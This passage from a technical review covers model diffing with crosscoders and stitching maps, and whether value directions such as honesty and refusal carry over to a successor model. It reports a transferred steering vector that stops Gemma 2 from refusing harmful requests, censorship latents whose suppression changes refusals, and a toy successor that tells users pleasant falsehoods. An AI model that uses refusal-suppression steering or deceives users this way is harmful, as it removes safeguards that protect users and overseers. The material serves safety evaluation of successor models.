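When a model's successor has a different architecture or base model, subtracting activations no longer works. A crosscoder can still compare the two because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken, who say they were the first to use crosscoders across architectures, compared two pairs of chat models in February 2026. They paired Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

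### Lining up the activations

A crosscoder needs both models' activations for the same piece of text, but the models divide text into tokens differently. Jiralerspong and Bricken's algorithm goes through both token sequences from left to right:

1. Skip spaces and special tokens, such as the markers around each message in a chat.
2. If the next token has the same text in both models, pair the two activations.
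3. If it doesn't, add tokens to whichever side has less text until the two sides match, and pair the activations at the last token on each side.
4. If the sides never match, discard the rest of the text.

If one model has "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the algorithm pairs the activation at "1989" with the one at "9". The last token is a reasonable choice because attention lets it draw on the tokens before it. The algorithm reached the end of 992 of 1,000 texts for Llama and Qwen, and 991 for the other pair. Most failures were chat texts with unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks or emoji.

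Step 1 may lose more than these failures do, because this comparison skips the markers between messages. Many of the chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues found were active mainly on those markers.

Different widths are easier to handle. GPT-OSS-20B's activation vectors have 2,880 entries and the DeepSeek model's have 4,096, so each model gets encoder and decoder matrices sized to match. Jiralerspong and Bricken also rescaled the activations so that neither model would dominate the loss, and left out any activation whose norm was more than twice the median. Qwen produces some with norms ten times the median, especially at the first token.

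There is no exact way to match the two models' layers. The researchers used a middle layer from each, layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B and layer 16 of the DeepSeek model. If one model has computed a feature by the chosen layer and the other computes it two layers later, the feature will look exclusive to the first model.

### A dictionary in three parts

Standard crosscoders favor shared latents, and this was a problem for Llama and Qwen too. Even the 500 latents most specific to Llama typically had a Qwen decoder vector about an eighth as long as the Llama one. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore designed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which divides the dictionary into A-only, B-only and shared latents before training starts:

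ĥ_A = D_A z_A + S_A z_S

ĥ_B = D_B z_B + S_B z_S

Here z_A, z_B and z_S are the activities of the A-only, B-only and shared latents. D_A and D_B contain the decoder vectors of the exclusive latents, and S_A and S_B contain each model's decoder vectors for the shared ones. The encoders are divided the same way, so an A-only latent depends only on model A's activations. Errors in reconstructing model B's activations never affect it, so training does not push it to be useful to both models.

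In the main experiments, each model had 5% of the 131,072 latents (about 6,550) to itself, and the two models shared the remaining 90%. The training data were 100 million pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chat conversations. Collecting the activations took a day on three GPUs, and training each crosscoder then took about a day on one GPU. The DFC explained 81.7% of the variance, the same as a standard crosscoder, so reserving latents did not make the reconstruction worse.

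One drawback of this design is that an A-only latent has no decoder vector for model B, however similar the models are. Its relative decoder norm is therefore no longer evidence that model B lacks the feature. Even if a developer compared a model with an identical copy of itself, about 13,000 of the DFC's latents would still be designated as exclusive. The limit on how many latents can be active at once makes the DFC less likely to store a shared feature twice, but doesn't prevent it.

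### A test with known answers

To test whether the DFC recovers real differences, Jiralerspong and Bricken created artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. Two artificial models shared 1,946 concepts, and the other 102 belonged to only one of them. For each data point, a few concepts were active at random strengths, and model A's activation was the sum of its active concepts plus a little noise. Model B's activation was a similar sum, but a random linear map and a shift had first changed the direction of every concept. A latent counted as recovering a concept if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's true direction.

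Over five random seeds, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real language models. But the DFC usually had more false positives. Some were shared concepts stored as exclusive, and others were latents that matched no concept.

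This test put the crosscoder with designated shared features at a disadvantage. Each of its designated latents must have the same decoder vector in both models, but the test gave the same concept different directions in the two models. The standard crosscoder is therefore the fairer comparison. However, the test favored crosscoders in general, because a single map linked every shared concept in one model to its counterpart in the other. Real models may not be related by a single map.

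Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the extra false positives acceptable because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. This is reasonable if developers can check all the candidates.

### Sending persona vectors through the shared latents

If the shared latents didn't pair the right features, the exclusive ones would mean little. As a check, Jiralerspong and Bricken used the shared latents to translate persona vectors from Llama to Qwen. They computed Llama's vectors for "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" (flattering) behavior without using the crosscoder. For each persona vector v_A, they found the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors were most similar to it, and averaged the Qwen decoder vectors of the same latents:

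v_B = Σ wᵢ d_B,ᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = cos(d_A,ᵢ, v_A)

They then rescaled v_B to the length of v_A and used it to steer Qwen. The translated sycophantic vector made Qwen excessively agreeable and flattering, much as the original did to Llama. The hallucinating vector made both models invent Nobel Prize winners. The evil vector made Llama's answers dark and nihilistic, and Qwen's manipulative and predatory.

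No single latent could account for these results. The highest cosine similarity between a latent and a persona vector was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. The ten latents closest to the sycophantic vector included ones for narcissistic first-person writing, sarcasm, marketing and formal business letters, which together seem to have produced something like flattery. These results are encouraging evidence that the shared latents connect related directions in the two models, but they are sample answers rather than measured rates of flattery. They also can't show whether the A-only and B-only latents are really exclusive.

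### The exclusivity score

For the exclusive latents, Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score that doesn't depend on the crosscoder's own matching. They fitted a stitching map between the two models' activations and used it to translate a latent's decoder vector from one model to the other. They steered the first model with the original vector and the second with the translated one, using open prompts such as "What's on your mind?" and ten different strengths. Claude Opus 4.1 then rated how similar the two models' changes in behavior were, from 1 to 5:

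exclusivity = 6 − similarity

A latent for legal time limits scored 1 because both models drifted toward talking about "problems". A latent for floating islands scored 5. Llama described itself as a floating island resort, while Qwen repeated sentences about "the user".

The researchers sampled 500 latents of each type from both crosscoders and scored those that were active and interpretable and had a clear steering effect. Scores for the DFC's exclusive latents clustered near 5, while many of the standard crosscoder's most exclusive latents scored 1. The shared latents of the two crosscoders had nearly identical scores.

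A score of 5 is weak evidence that the second model lacks a particular feature, because the translation can fail even if the model has it. Qwen can surely represent floating islands. A random sample of latents with the top score included ones for hiking trails, winter weather, leap years, dowries and the Django web framework. Both models are general-purpose chat models, so both can very likely represent all of these.

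The formula in the paper's appendix may cause some of these failures. A stitching map sends an activation h to Wh + b, where b is a constant offset. A direction d is a difference between two activations, so the offset should cancel, leaving only Wd. The formula adds b anyway, and if b is large, this would push every translated vector in the same direction.

But a poor map would affect the latents of both crosscoders, so the difference between the DFC and the standard crosscoder is more reliable than any single score. The results also depend on Claude's judgment. The researchers checked only 25 of its ratings by hand, and they also relied on it to describe the latents and measure the effects of steering.

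### Censorship, national pride and copyright

In Qwen, the DFC found a latent for alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Its automatic description mentions only subjects, such as human rights and political dissent in China, but steering it also changes the position Qwen takes. Qwen normally refuses to explain what happened on June 4, 1989. When Jiralerspong and Bricken suppressed the latent, Qwen described the protests and the use of the military against them. When they amplified it, Qwen defended the government's actions as maintaining social stability.

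In Llama, they found a latent for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it turned Llama's balanced answers about the United States into assertions of American superiority, while suppressing it had no clear effect. The researchers tested each of the two latents on 30 prompts at many steering strengths. Each latent had strong effects in its own model and almost none in the other. Each also appeared to be specific to one country, since Llama with the amplified latent described the United States even when asked to describe Italy.

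The DFC also found narrower Qwen latents for Taiwan, for Hong Kong and for Chinese loans to developing countries. When the researchers amplified the Taiwan latent and asked Qwen what was on its mind, Qwen replied that it represented the Chinese government.

The second comparison found a latent in GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppressing it made the model try to write out song lyrics it would normally refuse to give, though it mostly invented them and its answers became much less coherent. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Another latent made GPT-OSS-20B call itself ChatGPT, but reliably only at strengths where its answers were already incoherent.

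The DeepSeek model had a CCP latent that worked much like Qwen's. The DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen3 8B that DeepSeek trained further, so the two cases are not independent. Anthropic nevertheless presents the similarity as confirmation that the method can consistently find similar behaviors in different models.

The copyright latent is the best evidence that the DFC can find differences nobody is looking for. Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find censorship, because Rager and colleagues had reported in 2025 that a DeepSeek model refused questions on subjects sensitive to the party. They had not known about the difference in copyright refusals. The method doesn't reveal whether developers trained these behaviors deliberately or the models picked them up from their data.

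### Thousands of candidates

These latents are a tiny share of those the DFC classified as exclusive. The table shows how many remained after each step of the review.

| | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved for the model | About 6,550 | About 6,550 | About 6,550 | About 6,550 |
| Still active after training | 5,929 | 5,178 | 6,505 | 6,532 |
| Also interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 |
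| Flagged by Claude as important | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
| Highlighted for clear steering effects | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Claude flagged 1,063 latents, of which Jiralerspong and Bricken highlight eight. They say that most exclusive latents don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior. Most of the flagged latents concerned general safety subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking, and many had a close counterpart among the other model's exclusive latents. For example, Qwen and Llama each had an exclusive latent for attempts to bypass an AI model's safety rules, but both models refused similar requests in similar ways.

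Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the two models may produce the same behavior through different mechanisms. The DFC may also have failed to match a feature that both models share. The lookalikes resemble the mirror features described in a Transformer Circuits Thread update. The DFC produced mirror features in early tests on base models and their fine-tuned versions, too.

The flagging step also weakens the claim that the method needs no list of risks. The crosscoder needs none, but the researchers told Claude to look for harmful content and gave it a list that included prejudice, censorship, deception and violence. Claude could easily have missed a latent for an unwanted habit that sounds harmless, such as giving shorter answers to certain users.

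### Which findings survive a new seed?

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the Llama–Qwen DFC with three random seeds, and once each with smaller exclusive parts. The table shows which runs found the main latents.

| Latent | Standard crosscoder | DFC, 1% per model | DFC, 3% per model | DFC, 5% per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |
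| Chinese foreign lending | No | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |

The American exceptionalism latent therefore appeared in two of the three runs that differed only in their seed, and in four of the five DFC runs overall. Two thirds is the better estimate of how often a run with a new seed would produce it, though it comes from only three runs. The CCP latent appeared in every run.

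These counts treat latents as the same finding if their descriptions are similar, and some descriptions are broad. In one run, the CCP latent responded to authoritarian governments in general. In the run with 3% per model, the American exceptionalism latent responded to persuasive rhetoric with strong claims about American politics. The latents found in different runs may represent related subjects without controlling the same behavior.

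The standard crosscoder's CCP latent ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm. A reviewer would have found it by checking as many top-ranked latents as the main DFC gave reviewers for each model, about 6,550. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that a reviewer who checked only the top 1,310, the number the smallest DFC reserved for each model, would have missed it. The DFC's clearer advantage is that it found American exceptionalism and the narrower Chinese subjects, which the single standard run did not.

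### Lacking a direction is not lacking a concept

Jiralerspong and Bricken take the CCP latent in Qwen's exclusive part to show only that Qwen has a direction for the party's positions with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may still have learned those positions.

Suppose Qwen's latent is 1 when a text is about a politically sensitive subject and takes the official line, and 0 otherwise. Llama might have one direction for the subject and another for the official line, with values s and t that are each 0 or 1. No weighted sum of s and t equals Qwen's latent. The sum would have to be 0 when only the subject is present, so the weight of s must be 0, and the weight of t must be 0 for the same reason. But then the sum is also 0 when both are present. A later layer of Llama could still compute ReLU(s + t − 1), which is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise.

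A probe could also detect the combination in Llama's activations by checking whether s + t is greater than 1.5. A simpler test would be to ask Llama to write a statement in the party's style. Developers could run both tests before concluding that a successor has lost a concept.

### Mixtures of experts and other designs

Llama and Qwen have quite similar architectures, since both are dense transformers, which use all their weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a small network called a router sends each token to only a few of many separate MLPs, the "experts". *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compares the two designs in small five-layer models that use the same number of weights per token and were trained on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories.

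A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though each latent's two decoder vectors, one per model, had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers concluded that the crosscoder overstated how much the models had in common. But the models had started from different random weights, so even a perfectly shared feature could have unrelated vectors in the two activation spaces.

The crosscoder with designated shared features explained about 87% of the variance. Of its latents, 910 were specific to the MoE model, 3,226 were specific to the dense model and 18,940 were shared. The paper concludes that the MoE model learns fewer but more specialized features.

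The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The relative norms didn't fall into three clear groups, so the counts depend heavily on the cutoffs, which were loose. With a cutoff of 0.7, a "dense-only" latent can have an MoE vector up to 60% as long as its dense one, compared with 20% at Minder and colleagues' cutoff of 0.9. MoE-only latents were also active more often than shared ones, which is unexpected for specialized features. The researchers did not examine what the latents responded to, but recommend doing so next.

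*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) covers a wider range of designs. It uses only rotations to align five language models from four organizations, including one model that isn't a transformer. At the final layer, the aligned representations matched across models with an accuracy of 0.91 to 0.93. The alignment also worked for ordinary English sentences of an unfamiliar grammatical form, but not for mathematical or logical notation.

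The rotations did not work in the middle layers, where Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoders. Murphy and Brostow had more success with rotations in middle layers, but they matched the directions of single words rather than activations. A crosscoder can represent relationships that no rotation can, so it may still find shared features there. But a developer can't assume that the middle layers of two differently built models correspond, and needs a separate check, such as the persona-vector test, for each new pair.

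## Can a direction that carries a value be transferred to another model?

A developer who has found a direction for honesty in the predecessor may want to know whether the successor has it too. Searching the successor from scratch might turn up a different direction that gets the same label. The developer can instead translate the old direction into the successor's activation space and test whether it functions the same way there. Jiralerspong and Bricken did this for persona vectors, using the shared latents of a crosscoder. A stitching map is simpler because it needs no dictionary.

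### Fitting the map

Researchers run both models on the same text, choose a layer from each at about the same relative depth, and collect pairs of activations, h_A and h_B. They then look for a matrix M and an offset b such that

h_B ≈ Mh_A + b

A common way to find them is ridge regression, which makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖h_B − Mh_A − b‖² + α‖M‖_F²

The last term discourages large weights that fit chance patterns in the sample. M doesn't have to be square, so the models can have different widths.

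The text used to fit the map affects what a successful transfer shows. If researchers fitted the map on honest and dishonest answers, it could learn to send one model's honesty direction to the other's even if the two spaces had little else in common. If they fitted it on neutral text, such as encyclopedia sentences, the transfer could succeed only if honesty lay along directions that the map lines up for other reasons. However, a map fitted on neutral text is less accurate for text about honesty.

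Researchers fit a map in the opposite direction separately:

h_A ≈ M′h_B + b′

M′ is not the inverse of M. M has no inverse if the widths differ, and even if the widths are equal, two fitted maps rarely undo each other exactly.

### Steering directions and probes need different maps

A steering direction d is a difference between two activations, so the map's offset cancels and the translated direction is Md. The offset should also have cancelled in the exclusivity score.

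A probe is a rule for scoring activations. To apply model A's probe w to model B, researchers need to express h_A in terms of h_B, which takes the reverse map:

w · h_A ≈ w · (M′h_B + b′) = (M′ᵀw) · h_B + w · b′

The last term is a constant that shifts every score equally. The translated probe is therefore M′ᵀw, the transpose of the reverse map applied to w.

Suppose models A and B have activations with two entries, and model B triples the second one, so (x₁, x₂) becomes (x₁, 3x₂). The direction (1, 1) in model A becomes (1, 3) if it is used for steering. If it is used as a probe, it becomes (1, 1/3), because x₁ + ⅓(3x₂) = x₁ + x₂, the same score as in model A. The two results are 53° apart. Probing model B with (1, 3) would give x₁ + 9x₂, which mostly measures the second entry. If the map between the models is a rotation, the two results are the same, because probes are mapped by the transpose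 of the inverse, which for a rotation is the rotation itself.

The choice of formula makes a large difference in real models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment from Llama and Qwen models to Google's Gemma 3 12B. With the correct formula, the probes kept 86% to 91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes. With the steering formula, they kept between −10% and 17%. When the opposite error was made, and the probe formula was used to transfer a steering direction for truthfulness from Gemma to Llama, the direction pushed Llama slightly toward false answers.

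### Transfer within a family

Models from one family usually share a tokenizer and similar training data and differ mainly in size, so directions should transfer most easily between them. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps from small models to large ones and back in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They trained the two maps together, with a penalty when one failed to undo the other.

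One way to test how much information a map preserves is to run the early layers of one model, translate the activation, and run the later layers of the other model on the result. Translating from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a next-token loss of 3.08, about the same as the small model's own 3.07. Translating from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B gave 3.28, which is worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36), so a map can lose a lot of information even between closely related models.

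Probes transferred well. A probe trained on Pythia 70M was about as accurate on translated activations from Pythia 160M, averaged over eight classification tasks, as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Steering vectors transferred less consistently. Chen and colleagues built vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in a given European language and tested them on 163 prompts that didn't ask for that language. The translated vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with better results for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

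An analysis of SAE features in GPT-2 found a similar split. Features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. Directions for honesty or refusal presumably encode meaning, so a good average over many features is weak evidence that these particular directions transferred.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) generalize the idea in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*. They propose that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, a single affine map should relate some layer of one to some layer of the other for all similar inputs. They suggest this is because both models' activations are projections of one larger, universal feature space. The derivation assumes that a given text activates the same features to the same degree in both models, but for dispositions,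 this is what a developer wants to check.

One piece of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They fitted a linear map from the 9B model's SAE decoder vectors to the 2B model's and were left with an error of about 114, which they call strong evidence for a linear relationship. If all 16,384 decoder vectors have length 1, as is usual, the matrix being predicted has a norm of √16,384 = 128. A fit with 3,584 weights per column would reduce the error for unrelated random vectors to

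128 × √(1 − 3,584/16,384) ≈ 113

By this estimate, the fit is no better than chance. Their own random matrices gave much larger errors, possibly because their entries were larger.

Bello and colleagues' steering results are more convincing, and one of them concerns a disposition. They computed a direction from 128 harmless and 128 harmful instructions and used it to stop Gemma 2 from refusing harmful requests. GPT-4.1 rated the answers. A vector from the 2B model worked about as well in the 9B model as the 9B model's own vector, and transfer from the 9B to the 2B model also worked. But each point on the curves averages only 15 answers. The researchers also add the map's offset to the translated vector, although the offset should cancel. Sending a random vector through the same map would show how much of the effect comes from the offset.

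Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested transfer over the widest range of sizes, from Qwen3 1.7B to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The transferred direction shortens the model's reasoning by steering it away from rechecking its work. Vitenko built it with a natural language autoencoder, by editing descriptions of the model's activations at 35 points in one solution and averaging the resulting changes. On 400 mathematics problems, it cut the number of generated tokens by 30% in the original model and by 30% to 35% in three larger ones. Random directions transferred through the same maps made the answers longer.

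These savings are similar partly because Vitenko chose, for each model, the steering strength that brought its savings on practice questions closest to the smallest model's. A fairer comparison uses directions computed as a simple difference of means. The one built in the 8B model saved 26.7% of tokens there, and the one translated from the 1.7B model saved 22.0%, or 82% as much. The main direction lowered accuracy on competition problems by 3 to 7 percentage points at every model size, so its harmful side effects transferred too.

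### Transfer across families

Models from different companies have different tokenizers, data and designs. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend et al., 2025) starts from a labeled SAE for Gemma 2 2B, called a Concept Atlas. To steer another model, a user picks the atlas latents for a concept, such as four latents for dogs and cats, and a fitted rotation turns them into a direction in that model. The two models only have to process the same passages. Their tokens don't have to line up, because the method uses each feature's highest activation in a passage.

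One experiment compared steering vectors translated into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with native ones, computed directly in that model. The score is the share of answers that mention the chosen concept, rescaled so that 0 means no increase over the unsteered model and 100 means every answer mentions it. Averaged over five layers, native vectors scored 37.8, translated vectors 32.2 and random ones 2.5. Vectors translated with a map fitted by plain linear regression did little better than random ones.

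Sadeghi and Becker tested all six combinations of source and target among Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts. Steering strongly enough in almost any direction changes a model's answers, so they compared directions at strengths that caused the same side effect, measured as the average KL divergence on neutral sentences.

The table puts the results of these studies side by side. A native direction is one that researchers found in the target model itself.

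| Source | Models | What the direction changes | Effect relative to a native direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Language of the answer | Good for some languages, poor for others |
| Bello and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Refusal | About equal |
| Vitenko | Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | Length of reasoning | 82% |
| Puri and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.1 8B | Ten topics | 85% |
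| Sadeghi and Becker | Llama, Qwen and Gemma | Positive or negative sentiment | 65% to 93% |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Llama, Qwen and Gemma | Truthfulness | 44% to 69% |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Llama, Qwen and Gemma | Answering "I don't know" | 30% to 79% |

The percentages come from different measures, so only the last three rows are roughly comparable. In those rows, truthfulness and admitting ignorance generally transferred less well than sentiment.

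Probes transferred better than steering directions. For truthfulness and sentiment, translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance performance, and they kept a larger share than steering directions did in 11 of 12 cases. But probe performance levels off near its maximum, which hides losses. On a scale that corrects for this, probes kept 65% to 79% and led in 9 of 12 cases. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. All 12 also come from the same three models, so they are not independent.

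Some of the steering loss may come from the maps. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target's activations on new neutral text, but only 13% to 26% on the truthfulness texts.

### How much of this evidence concerns values?

Most of these directions do not carry a value. A vector that makes a model answer in French or mention gardening changes the language or topic of the text. Puri and colleagues also use the query "secrets and deception" to steer Llama toward text on that theme, but writing about deception is different from deceiving the user.

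The refusal result comes closest to transferring a value, but it has two interpretations. Bello and colleagues' direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Steering toward the harmless side might weaken the model's tendency to refuse, or it might leave that tendency unchanged and make the model represent the request as harmless. If the second interpretation is right, the transferred direction carries the recognition of harm rather than a value.

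Truthfulness is another near case. Sadeghi and Becker used TruthfulQA to measure how much steering raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. This margin can change without changing the model's answer. Honesty means saying what one believes, and an honest model can be mistaken, so a direction that favors true statements is not necessarily a direction for honesty.

Bello and colleagues ran the broadest test of values, using multiple-choice questions about behavior, such as whether the model would say that it can reach its goals better by being secretive and working unobserved. They steered Gemma 2 9B with its own vectors and with vectors from the 2B model, and found that the resulting preferences were highly correlated on most tasks. But they computed the correlation across questions at each steering strength. At a strength of zero, both runs are the same unsteered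 model, so the correlation is exactly 1. If steering has little effect, the correlation stays high whichever vectors are used. It would be better to compare the changes that the vectors cause.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's persona vectors for flattery and evil relate more directly to values, but the evidence for them consists of sample answers. In other work on steering vectors, however, Oozeer and colleagues got mixed or negative results with affine maps and mainly used a nonlinear network to translate between models, according to Bello and colleagues.

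### Representing honesty without acting on it

Even a perfect translation of the direction may not transfer the value, because two models can represent honesty in the same way while only one of them acts on it.

Consider a toy model that decides whether to tell a user something pleasant. Its activation has two entries: u is how much the user wants to hear the claim, and f is 1 if the claim is false and 0 if it is true. The model makes the claim if

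u − gf > 0

where g is how strongly its later layers respond to falsehood. In the predecessor, g = 2. For a pleasant falsehood, u and f are both 1, the sum is −1, and the model keeps quiet.

If a successor has the same activations but g = 0, the sum is 1 and the successor outputs the falsehood to the user. The stitching map between the two models is still perfect, CKA is 1, and the predecessor's probe for falsehood works perfectly in the successor, even though the representation of the falsehood no longer affects the output.

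Steering exposes this difference, because raising f changes the predecessor's decision but not the successor's. But steering can miss another kind of difference. Suppose a second successor has g = 2, like the predecessor, but its f is always lower by 1. For a pleasant falsehood, f is now 0, the sum is 1, and this model also tells the user the falsehood. Yet the steering direction has the same effect per unit as in the predecessor. The models differ only by a constant shift, which the stitching map puts in its offset b, and b cancels when researchers translate a direction.

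The Activation Difference Lens, for example, detects a constant shift after narrow fine-tuning. If the successor starts from the predecessor's weights, a developer can measure such a shift by subtracting one model's activations from the other's. If it doesn't, b also contains arbitrary differences in where the two models' activations are centered, so its size along the honesty direction has no clear meaning.

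### The best detector is often a poor lever

Real models also show a gap between reading a concept and changing behavior. Sadeghi and Becker studied it with a family of directions that runs from a good detector to the plain difference of means:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and Σ describes how much activations vary within each group. When λ is very large, w_λ points along Δμ. When λ is small, w_λ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons other than the concept.

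Suppose true and false answers differ by 2 along one axis, with a variance of 4, and by 1 along another, with a variance of 0.1. The best detector weights each axis by the difference divided by the variance, which gives 0.5 and 10, so it relies almost entirely on the second axis. If the later layers use the first axis to compute the output, pushing along the detector's direction will hardly change that output.

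In all three models, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment used a λ close to the average variance within a group, while directions closer to Δμ steered most strongly. At that λ, the truthfulness probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as Δμ for the same side effect. The reverse was clearest in Gemma, where Δμ for truthfulness worked for steering but ranked a true answer above a false one only 60% of the time (chance is 50%). For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, although this depended partly on which text the researchers chose for the two tests.

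Vitenko's work contains a similar case. A probe predicted fairly well whether the model was about to usefully check its own reasoning, with a score of 0.84 where 0.5 is chance. But neither of two attempts to make the steering more selective improved the balance between accuracy and length.

Vitenko also tested whether a translated reading reflects the model or only the text. The small Qwen3 model and a larger one processed the same passages, and Vitenko measured how likely each was to start doubting its reasoning next. The small model's autoencoder described both models' activations. Differences between the descriptions were only weakly related to differences in the models' tendency to doubt, with rank correlations between 0.07 and 0.19. The descriptions mostly reflected the shared passage. A developer who transfers an honesty probe to a successor could have the same problem, because the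 probe may detect that a statement is false without showing whether the successor is inclined to make it.

### Tests that could tell the cases apart

A developer can add the translated direction to the successor's activations, or remove each activation's component along it. If the successor shares the predecessor's activation space, the developer can also replace that component with the predecessor's value for the same prompt. The table shows what each intervention would do to the toy models when the claim is a pleasant falsehood.

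| Successor | Falsehood probe | Raise f by 1 | Set f to 0 | Insert the predecessor's f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts like the predecessor | Works | Stays quiet, more firmly | Makes the claim | No change |
| Ignores falsehood (g = 0) | Works | No change | No change | No change |
| Has a weaker signal (f lower by 1) | Works | Stops making the claim | No change | Stops making the claim |

The probe can't distinguish between any of the three, but the interventions together can. Minder, Slocum and colleagues used the last kind of replacement to test whether a fine-tuned model used its shifted direction. This test doesn't work for a separately trained successor, because a map with an offset would translate the predecessor's value into the successor's usual value, including the shift. For such a successor, the developer has to combine the results of adding and removing the direction with a record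 of how the model behaves without intervention.

Results from real models are harder to interpret than this table suggests. Removing a component may have no effect because the network holds the same information elsewhere. Adding one may have the intended effect through a pathway that the model never uses on its own. A random direction sent through the same map is therefore an essential control.

Sadeghi and Becker tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma on obscure factual questions, steering each model toward "unknown" with its own direction. On questions that the models answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering made them admit ignorance more often, by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points respectively. Random directions with the same side effect raised that rate by 7, 9 and 1 points. On questions where the models consistently repeated a wrong answer, the "unknown" direction raised it by only 5, 4 and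 2 points. Steering thus mostly affected answers that were already inconsistent, so a direction that works on such questions may not work on those a model answers consistently.

### When steering is unreliable to begin with

A transfer can also fail because the original vector was unreliable. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined steering in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behavior and personality, which are much closer to dispositions than gardening or French are. Vectors that work on average often have little effect on individual questions, or have the opposite of the intended effect. Braun cites Tan and colleagues, who had found that some behaviors could not be steered at all and that vectors often failed when the style of the prompt changed.

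A vector's average effect can hide how much the effect varies between questions. One vector might raise a model's preference for honest answers by 0.2 on every question. Another might raise it by 1 on 60% of questions and lower it by 1 on the other 40%. Both have an average effect of 0.2, but a developer could rely only on the first. Transfer studies should therefore compare native and translated vectors question by question.

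A steering vector is the average of many differences between paired examples. Braun found that it tends to be more reliable if those differences point in similar directions, and if examples with and without the behavior are well separated along the vector. Developers can check both before steering. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior. Transferring the vector to another model with a linear stitching map can't fix this problem.

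The angle between two vectors is a poor guide to whether they have the same effect. Braun built vectors for the same behaviors from seven kinds of prompts, and they pointed in different directions but performed similarly. Sadeghi and Becker found the same across models. Sentiment directions from Llama and Qwen had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own Δμ, yet they steered Gemma 72% and 70% as strongly as Δμ did. A low cosine similarity therefore doesn't prove that a value is missing. Two models could also use different features to produce an equal effect.

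### The case for transfer and the case against

Those who expect value directions to transfer can point out that truthfulness changed as intended in all six pairings of models from three companies. The maps used were fitted without labeled true or false answers, and they fitted such text poorly. Murphy and Brostow's rotated word directions also changed outputs as intended. A successor from the same company probably resembles its predecessor more than Llama resembles Gemma, since it often inherits much of the training data and sometimes the tokenizer. The refusal result within Gemma 2 is consistent with this. On this view, present experiments underestimate what a developer could achieve with better maps and more similar models.

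A skeptic can accept all these results and still deny that they concern the successor's values. Training on the same human text gives both models the concepts of truth, harm and flattery, and their later layers ways to respond to those concepts. The training that turns a base model into an assistant then determines how strongly the model responds and in which situations. Two successors could react identically to a translated refusal vector even if one normally refuses dangerous requests and the other normally complies.

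The skeptic's argument is stronger about whether a value has survived, because none of these experiments compared how two models use a direction when nobody steers them. But the developer can still test a translated direction. If adding it changes the successor's honesty and adding a random direction doesn't, the developer can remove the translated direction during ordinary conversations and see whether the successor becomes less honest.

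## Do internal features shift before behavior does?

The comparisons so far are mostly between a finished successor and its predecessor. Developers can also compare the starting model with each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. If a model's internals changed before its behavior did, developers could stop a bad training run before the model gave its first harmful answer.

### What would count as a lead

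To test for this, researchers have to set two alarms before training starts. The internal alarm goes off when a measurement of the activations passes a threshold, and the behavioral alarm goes off when the share of bad answers passes another. The lead time is

lead = step of the behavioral alarm − step of the internal alarm

A positive lead means little unless both alarms go off equally often when nothing is wrong. If an alarm has a random 10% chance of going off at each checkpoint, and a model's behavior turns bad at the seventh, the alarm will go off before then in 47% of runs (1 − 0.9⁶).

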